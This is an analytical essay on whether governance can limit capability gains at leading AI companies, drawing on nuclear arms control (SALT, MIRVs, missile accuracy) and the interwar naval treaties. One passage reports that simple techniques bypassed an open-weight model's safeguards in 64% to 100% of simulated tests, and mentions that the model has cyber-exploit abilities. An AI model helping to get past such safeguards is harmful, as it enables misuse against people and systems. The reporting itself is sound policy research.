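# Can Governance Limit Capability Gains at the Leading AI Companies?

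## The difference between limiting spread and limiting improvement

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of its proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, credited security guarantees, export controls, sanctions, norms and treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with limiting the spread. He acknowledged that efforts to restrain the states that already had the bomb were less successful. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still aimed 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other.

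AI policy could end up with the same record. Governments might limit who can get the most capable models while the few companies that build them keep improving them. That would be a decent result for anyone who mainly fears dangerous tools reaching criminals or hostile states. It would do little for anyone who fears what the most capable systems might themselves do, a fear behind many of the 2026 calls for the leading companies to slow down.

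### Spread, more units and better units

Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a capability to actors that did not have it. Vertical proliferation occurs when actors that already have the capability acquire more systems or better ones. A quantitative limit restricts how many systems an actor may have, while a qualitative limit restricts how good those systems may be, or the testing and research that would improve them.

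Pakistan's first bomb was horizontal proliferation. A nuclear state that builds a hundred more copies of a warhead it already makes has more units. Now suppose that the same state builds no new warheads but halves the distance by which its missiles miss. No new country has the bomb and the warhead count has not moved, yet the arsenal is far more dangerous to hardened targets such as missile silos. The usual approximation for a warhead's power against such a target is

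K = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

where Y is the explosive yield and CEP, the "circular error probable", is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four. To get the same gain from yield alone the state would need warheads eight times as powerful, because 8^(2/3) is 4. An inspector who only counted warheads would notice nothing.

Most AI cases can be classified the same way. A capability has spread when a company that had trailed the field trains a model as good as the best, and it has improved when a company already in front trains a better one.

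Data centres are hard to classify because they can increase both the quantity and the quality of a leading company's AI. Using them to serve more customers with the same model is much like building more warheads of the same design. But the same chips can also train the next model, whereas building more warheads does not improve their design. A quantitative limit on hardware can therefore also work as a qualitative limit, and unrestricted construction of data centres can undermine a qualitative limit that seems strict.

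### When improvement feeds spread

The spread of AI capabilities is harder to separate from their improvement when followers can copy the leaders' gains. Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb also spread quickly despite secrecy, but a state that wanted one still needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that rivals can steal. Rivals can also hire the people who made the model, read the published methods, or train their own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation.

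A case from 2026 shows how fast an ability can spread. In the spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its account the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish without human help, and limited its release to trusted defenders. About five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai had GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with Claude's deserves some caution.

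The timing does not prove copying, because Z.ai may have reached the same ability through its own research. People often suspect distillation in Chinese models, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised it only as a possible explanation for the weak cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

If followers mostly copy the leading companies, restraint at those companies slows everyone because there is less to copy, but if followers mostly develop capabilities themselves, the same restraint lets them catch up and then pass. GLM-5.3 was horizontal proliferation, whatever caused it, because the capability rose among people who had lacked it. Limiting improvement can also reduce later spread, whereas limiting spread mostly leaves the leading companies free to improve.

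### What makes a model more capable

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that OpenAI used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, to train GPT-4. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Belfield's whole case for governing AI through chips assumes that compute and data will continue to drive progress, and Belfield acknowledged that large algorithmic improvements would weaken that case.

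Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. The quality of data matters as well as the amount, and developers now write or generate much of it, such as problems with answers that a computer can check. For these reasons, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expected models to keep improving under a ceiling on training compute, even one below what companies commonly use.

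Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, support Finke's argument. Epoch estimates that the original GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scores 126 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight points apart. A cap set in 2023 at GPT-4's level of training compute would not have stopped anyone from training DeepSeek-V3.2.

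Part of that difference comes from inference, the running of a trained model. A model that works through a problem at length does better than one that answers immediately, and an operator with enough chips can run many copies at the same time. Inference now affects capability so much that testers have to set a limit on it. When the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack, they allowed it 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

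Better algorithms and data depend on research labour. People do this work, and AI models do a growing share of it, so a more capable model can help build its successor. Inference feeds back into improvement because the chips that run a model for customers can also run it to do research.

A training compute cap restricts training compute but no other input. A research compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing that may go to improving AI capabilities, affects experiments and AI research labour. A pause could restrict all of these inputs, depending on how its drafters define frontier work. Licensing applies to a training run or a finished model, so it affects the inputs indirectly.

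### Leaders and followers in late 2026

An incumbent, or leading developer, is a company that can already train models at or near the highest existing capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify in late 2026, and others come close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows Elon Musk's company xAI between Anthropic and Google in March on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In April, Meta released a model within about four points of the top score on Epoch's index. The main followers are the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

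How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, also at Epoch AI, estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

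Votes on everyday requests are a weak guide to how well models do the hardest work. Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding on Arena, which ranks models by such votes. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, full control over what the target machine runs, on 41 exploit development tasks. The most capable models reached it on 20 of them on average.

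*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry judged GLM-5.3's cyber abilities to be level with those of closed models from half a year earlier.

The lag is roughly four to eight months, with the longer estimates on harder tasks. The true lag may be longer, because outsiders can only measure models they can test. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

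### Chip export controls, a policy against spread

The largest existing attempt to hold followers back is the American restriction on selling AI chips to China. It began on October 7, 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Chips make a good choke point because few companies can supply what is needed to make them. Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters. Belfield proposed using the controls as the basis for a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with approved AI regulation could import the best chips.

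The controls have loosened and tightened by turns. Until January 2026, officials' default was to refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now judge applications for China case by case, though the most advanced chips remain off limits. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

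Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one such provider, Singapore-based Megaspeed, which rented out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and which investigators also suspect of diverting chips to China.

A rule in force since November 19 covers renting chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export law. That threshold equals about 570 of the most powerful chips that January's rule opened to case-by-case review, far fewer than a frontier data centre uses. Exporters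 also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS used the same rule to drop a 2025 export classification for AI model weights, which had at least addressed the copying of trained models.

These rules do not slow the leading companies. The January terms protect those companies' supply of chips. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. The November licence requirements for the five added countries exempt qualifying buyers with American headquarters. If the controls worked perfectly, the leading companies would have at least as many chips as before.

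It is hard to tell whether export controls on chips limit spread, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would be without them. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, and the model scored nearly as well less than six months later. A shortage of chips may well have kept Moonshot's training runs small, but it did not keep the company years behind.

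### Four tests for a qualitative limit

It helps to judge a limit on improvement by asking four separate questions, because a treaty or law can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Did the parties comply? Secret violations count against a limit even if they come to light only decades later.
2. Did the limited feature stop advancing? A ceiling far above what anyone has, or wants, is easy to obey and changes nothing. There should be some reason to think that the feature would otherwise have advanced.
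3. Did the parties regain the same power by another route? A treaty that froze warhead yields could win perfect compliance while better guidance made every missile several times more effective. Finke's expectation about training compute has the same shape: the cap holds, and models improve through algorithms and data.
4. Did the limit last? The right length depends on the pace of the technology. One year of restraint would hardly register in the history of missile design, but it is longer than most estimates of the distance between the leading AI companies and their followers.

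## How nuclear arsenals improved under treaties that slowed their spread

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets different duties for states that had nuclear weapons and states that did not. Under Article I, the nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons or help anyone else make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to acquire or build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear sites. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming.

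No article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the number or quality of the nuclear states' weapons, and the drafters knew this. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) points out that Article VI requires members to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude any. Enough states without the bomb wanted the treaty's protection against nuclear-armed neighbours even if the nuclear powers never disarmed. The vague promise of disarmament made their second-class status easier to accept, and the treaty's review conferences gave them a place to keep objecting to it.

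### How much the treaty did to slow the spread

In early 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. After India's first test in 1974 the CIA named ten more candidates, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs.

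Historians mostly argue about how much credit the treaty deserves. In Asterisk, Robichaud gave more credit to governments that weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them. He compared the early treaty to a white picket fence. France, China and several other states with weapons programmes declined to join, and inspectors could examine only what a government chose to declare.

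Those governments did not choose freely, however. After India's test, the main exporters listed nuclear goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and both superpowers pressured allies that relied on them for protection. Cameron, for example, describes a 1963 understanding in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear, American troops stayed in the country, and the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, and West Germany only ratified it in 1975.

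India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built their weapons outside the treaty. That could mean that the treaty restrained its members, or that governments that wanted the bomb refused to sign, so comparing members with non-members also does not establish how much the treaty mattered. The treaty probably had most of its effect in combination with the other pressures on governments.

### SALT I froze missiles but not warheads

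The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The United States had stopped at 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), while the Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year. But the United States was testing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

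A ban on MIRVs had to come early. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a side had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, used American archives to trace how the two sides missed their chance:

- **August 1968.** The United States flew its first MIRV test. By June 1969 it had flown seven, with 21 more planned over the following year.
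- **Mid-1969.** Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. If an agreement left some weapons out, he warned, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon forbade him to put the proposal to the Soviets.
- **April 1970.** The White House offered a MIRV ban that it expected Moscow to refuse. It covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment but not testing, and no inspections.
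- **Summer 1970.** The United States finished testing.

Each side's offer allowed the work that side still needed to do. Under the American offer, the United States could have kept building and storing a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while Soviet engineers could not have tested theirs. Under the Soviet offer, Soviet engineers could have caught up, and the United States would have had no way to check Soviet factories.

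Once the United States had finished its tests, a test ban alone would have kept the Soviet Union behind for as long as the ban lasted. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, later told interviewers for the National Security Archive that Moscow also had to consider that if the agreement collapsed, the United States would have a finished weapon ready to deploy while the Soviet Union would have nothing.

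Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the five-year Interim Agreement in May 1972. It froze ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also limited launchers on submarines to 656 and 740, or 710 and 950 if the two sides retired older launchers. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, SALT I "limited neither MIRVs, nor warheads and modernization of existing weapons".

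The agreement's one qualitative rule barred both sides from converting a launcher for "light" missiles into one for "heavy" missiles, or enlarging a silo's dimensions by more than 15%. *Vladivostok and Beyond*, by Firmage and Henry, showed how little this achieved. A silo that is 15% deeper and 15% wider has about 50% more volume, because 1.15³ is 1.52. The Soviet Union replaced some of its SS-11 missiles, which could lift about 2,500 pounds, with SS-19s that could lift about 7,500. The United States had defined a heavy missile only in a unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union had never accepted, so the swap broke no agreed rule.

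The freeze on launchers held, but the number of warheads rose. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives year-by-year figures from Soviet archives. Not counting the oldest types, the Soviet Union had 1,293 ICBMs in 1972, each with one warhead. In 1985 it had 1,397, and Podvig's figures imply that they carried about 6,100 separately aimed warheads. The United States had about 2,200 warheads on 1,054 ICBMs by the mid-1970s.

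Totals that include submarines and bombers show the same thing. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) collects the Pentagon's public estimates, which gave the United States 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 5,000 at the start of 1979, and 9,000 and 7,000 two years later. Norris and Cochran thought these estimates were too low for both countries.

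SALT I did restrain the Soviet missile buildup. Firmage and Henry calculated that if the Soviet Union had kept building at its earlier pace, it would have had nearly 2,800 ICBMs after five more years. With MIRVs on that many missiles, the Soviet arsenal could have grown much larger than it did. But the agreement did not stop the growth of nuclear striking power.

### Why neither side gave up MIRVs

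Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later said that when Congress was hostile to defence spending, MIRVs were a low-cost way to modernize without building more missiles. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, similarly said in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme during the Vietnam War that could answer the Soviet missile build-up.

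The White House also expected to win a contest over quality. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. That advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973, deployed them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world". In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon did not believe him and argued that everyone involved had known what would happen. The record supports Krepon, since the US arms control agency had warned in 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads.

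Nobody can know now whether Moscow would have accepted a ban, because the United States never made an offer that the Soviets had much reason to accept. Kissinger wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints. But a member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials had said to him that they thought their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though the Americans had already tested and the Soviets had not. He also recalled that the delegation asked to add a production ban to the American offer and that Washington refused.

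In 1973 Kissinger proposed freezing tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with these weapons and the Soviet Union without them. Brezhnev rejected the proposal. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

Cameron adds that American allies had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. Once the Soviet Union matched the number of American missiles, Washington tried to keep that trust by pointing to the quality of its weapons. On this account, the United States improved its arsenal partly to stop its allies from building their own. Cameron concedes that the technological edge had doubtful military value, but American leaders thought their allies would notice if the United States lost it.

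### What accuracy did to the same missile

In addition to the increase in warheads per missile, the Soviet SS-18, the largest missile of the period, became far more accurate. Podvig gives the figures needed to apply the earlier formula for power against hardened targets, K = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP², to three versions of the SS-18 that each carried ten warheads.

| Version | In service from | Yield per warhead | Miss distance (CEP) | K, compared with the first version |
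|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-36M | 1974 | 0.4 megatons | 0.70 km | 1 |
| R-36MUTTH | 1979 | 0.5 megatons | 0.37 km | 4.2 |
| R-36M2 | 1988 | 0.8 megatons | 0.22 km | 16 |

For the first version, K is 0.4^(2/3) ÷ 0.70², or about 1.1. For the last it is 0.8^(2/3) ÷ 0.22², or about 17.8, sixteen times as much. Most of the gain came from accuracy. Doubling the yield multiplied K by only 1.6, while the shorter miss distance multiplied it by ten. To get the same gain from yield alone, Soviet designers would have needed ten warheads of about 26 megatons each on one missile. The SS-18's largest warhead was 20 megatons, and a missile could carry only one.

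A sixteenfold rise in K increases the number of silos destroyed by less than sixteen times. If shots scatter evenly around the target, the chance that a silo survives one shot is 0.5 raised to a power proportional to K. If a warhead from 1974 had a 10% chance of destroying a particular silo, the 1979 version would have had a 35% chance and the 1988 version about an 82% chance.

These improvements would not have counted against a cap on the number of missiles. According to Podvig's data, the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s in every year from 1984 to 1990, but between 1988 and 1990 it replaced 58 of them with the most accurate version.

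A cap on explosive power would have done no better. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the average yield of American weapons fell from a peak above one megaton to just above 200 kilotons, and total megatonnage declined steadily from the mid-1960s. Reducing a warhead's yield from one megaton to 200 kilotons cuts K by about two thirds, but landing it about 40% closer to the target makes up the loss.

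Accuracy was also hard for the other side to measure. American intelligence estimated the miss distance of the 1979 generation of Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, but the SS-18's was about 370. That mistake alone made each SS-18 warhead look 1.7 to 2.8 times as lethal as it was. In 1981 American analysts believed that the Soviet Union could already destroy 75% to 80% of the Minuteman silos, which held most American ICBMs, by firing two warheads at each. Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union barely reached that ability in 1991. By then, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped justify a new round of American missiles.

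Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had focused on the number of weapons and neglected the race to improve their technology, including their accuracy. The SS-18 is a clear example of this problem.

### Later treaties cut numbers deeply

After the Cold War, the treaties limited numbers much more strictly. START, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 counted warheads, and New START, from 2010, allowed 1,550 deployed ones. U.S. government data for March 2019 show 1,365 American and 1,461 Russian warheads. The American figure is about 85% below the Pentagon's count for 1981. The real fall was somewhat smaller, because New START counts each bomber as one warhead, however many it can carry.

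Better accuracy cannot fully make up for cuts of this size, because each warhead can be used only once. When a warhead already has an 80% or 90% chance of destroying its target, making it more accurate adds little, and the number of warheads again determines how much an arsenal can destroy. The SALT years alone therefore don't show that numerical limits are useless, since these cuts came later.

Still, the treaties did not stop the two countries from improving the weapons they kept. Woolf (2020) observed in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that both replaced ageing systems and added new technology throughout five decades of negotiations. American officials often defended this as a way to get better treaties. In May 2020, President Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, warned that cutting modernization during talks would hand the initiative to Russia or China.

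Woolf tested that claim against the main treaties and found the link weak:

- The Nixon administration treated its missile defence system as a bargaining chip for the 1972 treaty on such defences. But the system had survived in the Senate by one vote, and Moscow had its own reasons to avoid an expensive race.
- When the United States deployed new missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They came back in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power.
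- American defence spending rose by a third between 1981 and 1986, but START made no progress while budgets were climbing. It took nine years to negotiate, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to count the new American weapons.

Woolf accepts one clear case, START II, which the United States negotiated from a position of strength in 1992, getting terms that would have eliminated Russia's land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But Russia was then in economic and political crisis, and the treaty never took effect.

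Modernization did have a bargaining role inside Washington. Cameron notes that the Nixon administration pressed on with a new ICBM, a new submarine missile and a new bomber partly to win the Pentagon's approval for SALT I. President Obama paired New START with a plan to overhaul the whole American arsenal. Both administrations limited the number of weapons while promising to improve them.

That overhaul is now under way. The United States is developing the Sentinel missile to replace its Minuteman ICBMs and is building Columbia-class submarines and B-21 bombers. Russia has been developing a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, to replace the SS-18. New START would not have prevented any of these programmes. It limited how many strategic weapons each side could deploy, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor.

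### Whether nuclear history is evidence about AI

Many specialists think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers. The article also argues that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs.

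Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that AI differs from nuclear technology in who builds it and how easily it moves. Companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. A reactor is hard to ship in secret, unlike a released model. Nuclear energy programmes can also avoid the steps that only a bomb requires, but no such steps separate a model that helps chemists design drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent.

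These differences are real, but most of them concern spread. If AI has no equivalent of uranium and its products can be copied, a non-proliferation treaty for AI would probably do worse than the nuclear one did, but that doesn't make improvement any easier to limit. The point about performance makes improvement more important for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A state with 300 crude bombs could already deter its enemies, while an AI company with last year's model has fallen behind. Klyman and Piliero list "advantages that don't plateau" among the features that set AI apart. For the same reason, the reassurance offered by the later nuclear cuts may not apply to AI. Accuracy brought smaller gains once a warhead was almost certain to destroy its target, and nobody has shown that AI capability has a similar ceiling.

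Private ownership could make AI easier or harder to limit. In SALT, each government had to restrain its own armed forces. A government that wants to limit AI can pass laws that bind companies, as it does with other industries. But MIRVs had no customers outside the military, whereas AI companies earn money from each better model, so they would lose more by stopping.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends comparing AI to nuclear technology while accepting that the two differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and found that many did not need the two technologies to be alike. Some use concepts such as deterrence to describe how competition in AI differs. Others use nuclear history to show that people have seriously considered radical proposals before, such as international control of all dangerous nuclear work. Others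 look for warnings. Hatz argues that if a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, finding out why is itself useful. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" do this when they explain why inspectors would struggle with software, and some researchers have turned to chips as a result.

Hatz's reply is convincing but limited, because the review only included works that set out to learn from nuclear history. It therefore shows how researchers use the analogy better than it shows how often the analogy misleads them. Hatz also reports a warning from several of these researchers that there has been only one nuclear age, and that nobody can rerun it without the treaties.

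The nuclear record therefore cannot be used to predict how much a particular limit would slow AI. It is better evidence of how rivals behave when they cap something easy to count but leave open a cheaper way to gain the same power. American and Soviet leaders used that alternative even though their own advisers had told them what would follow. Their behaviour did not depend on the properties of uranium, and a cap on training compute would leave similar alternatives open.

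## Treaty ceilings on the size and design of weapons

SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but let both sides improve the missiles inside them, so it did not prevent MIRVs. Some other treaties limited quality directly by setting a ceiling, which lets a country keep a type of weapon as long as none exceeds a stated size or level of performance. Proposals to cap the computing used to train an AI model have the same form.

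A ceiling must apply to a feature that officials can measure and that rises with the power they worry about. The naval powers that won the First World War limited the tonnage of warships because a heavier ship can carry bigger guns and thicker armour.

### The Washington limits of 1922

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the size of each ship, the calibre of its guns and, for some classes, each country's total tonnage (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

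| Class | Largest ship | Largest gun | Total tonnage per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | United States and Britain 525,000; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with two of up to 33,000 allowed | 8 inches | United States and Britain 135,000; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 |
| Cruisers and smaller warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | No limit |

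The parties also agreed to a building holiday under which, with a few exceptions, none of them could start a new capital ship until November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to their old battleships, but most could not change the side armour or the main guns. The treaty also barred the parties from transferring warships to other navies or building oversized ones for them.

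Even a ship's weight needed a definition, because it depends on what is on board. American battleships had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones rarely left the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted towards the limit, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and provisions but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, points out that no ship was ever in this condition but calls the definition a useful compromise.

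Each government told the others when it started a new capital ship or carrier, and reported the ship's planned weight, length, beam and draught. No inspectors checked these figures, but the dimensions made the weight partly checkable, because a floating ship displaces its own weight in water. A government could still hide extra weight by understating the draught.

### Battleships stopped growing

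The 35,000-ton ceiling was below the weight of the largest capital ship already at sea, the British battlecruiser Hood, which the treaty listed at 41,200 tons and let Britain keep. Navies were already planning larger ships. The treaty's scrapping schedules list 13 unfinished American capital ships and six unfinished Japanese ones. They also cover eight Japanese ships not yet started and four British battlecruisers, "building or projected", of about 48,000 tons each. No navy commissioned a capital ship larger than Hood in the rest of the 1920s or the 1930s. Few arms control agreements have such clear evidence that they stopped an imminent improvement.

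Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on the United States and Britain. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan.

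The ban on changing main guns led to a dispute in the 1920s, when the American navy wanted to raise the maximum elevation of the guns on some of its older battleships so that they could fire further. Britain objected that this would break the treaty's ban on changes to the "general type of mounting", but the United States disagreed. The treaty set a precise limit on a gun's calibre but did not make clear whether its range could be increased.

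### The race moved to cruisers and carriers

The treaty did less to limit cruisers. Its ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was slightly above the largest cruisers then in service, and the treaty didn't limit how many a country could build. All five signatories soon treated the ceiling as a design target, building cruisers at or near the maximum size.

Eric Edelman, a former US under secretary of defence, described this shift in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. The negotiators had concentrated on battleships, then the most destructive ships afloat, and had taken little account of submarines and air power, so competition moved into whatever they had left unlimited.

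Cruisers replaced only part of the lost power. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so an 8-inch shell weighs about an eighth as much as a 16-inch one, and a cruiser could not fight a battleship on equal terms. Even if the signatories had built only extra cruisers, the treaty would still have reduced the strength of their fleets.

Carriers mattered more in the end. The treaty let each country turn two of the capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. In December 1941 the Akagi and the Kaga took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, which sank or damaged eight American battleships.

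The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size, guns and total tonnage of carriers. But a carrier's striking power comes from its aircraft, and the treaty did not limit their range, speed or bomb load. Aircraft improved so much between 1922 and 1941 that a carrier of the same tonnage became far more dangerous. Civilian aviation and air forces would have driven that improvement without the treaty, but the treaty gave navies four large hulls and a reason to turn them into carriers. Few people in 1922 could have known how much carriers would matter, and the treaty classed all existing ones as "experimental".

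Another gap was that the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards a country's total. Japan designed the light carrier Ryūjō to exploit this.

### The London treaties and the collapse

The Washington drafters expected technology to change, so they scheduled a conference for about eight years after the treaty took effect to consider amendments. Many of the changes came in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and counted carriers of any size toward the carrier limit. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They divided cruisers into two groups, those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those without, and set a separate limit for each.

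Japan responded with the Mogami-class cruisers, which Naval Gazing calls probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons, but they displaced about 11,000. Each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and so counted in the lighter group. Their designers had planned for a later change to 8-inch guns, which Japan made after leaving the treaty system.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) notes that Germany cheated too. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty but accepted the 35,000-ton ceiling in a 1937 agreement with Britain. It announced the battleship Bismarck at that weight and built it at about 41,000 tons, roughly 17% over. Cheating on this scale gives a real advantage in battle, but Japan went much further once no limit applied. Its battleship Yamato, laid down in 1937, weighed about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. A ceiling can therefore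 hold back even a country that breaks it, because larger violations are harder to hide.

Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty in December 1934, so the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japanese designers started work on the Yamato in 1934, while the treaty was still in force. This did not violate the treaty, which limited the ships a country could build or acquire but not the ones it could design.

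The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936 to keep the ceilings in place without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and cut the largest permitted battleship gun from 16 inches to 14. But if any of the Washington signatories failed to accept the smaller gun by April 1937, the limit would return to 16 inches. Japan refused. By then Britain had designed its new King George V class around 14-inch guns and could not change the design without a long delay. The United States had started later and switched its next battleships to 16-inch guns. In 1938 the three countries raised the tonnage limit to 45,000.

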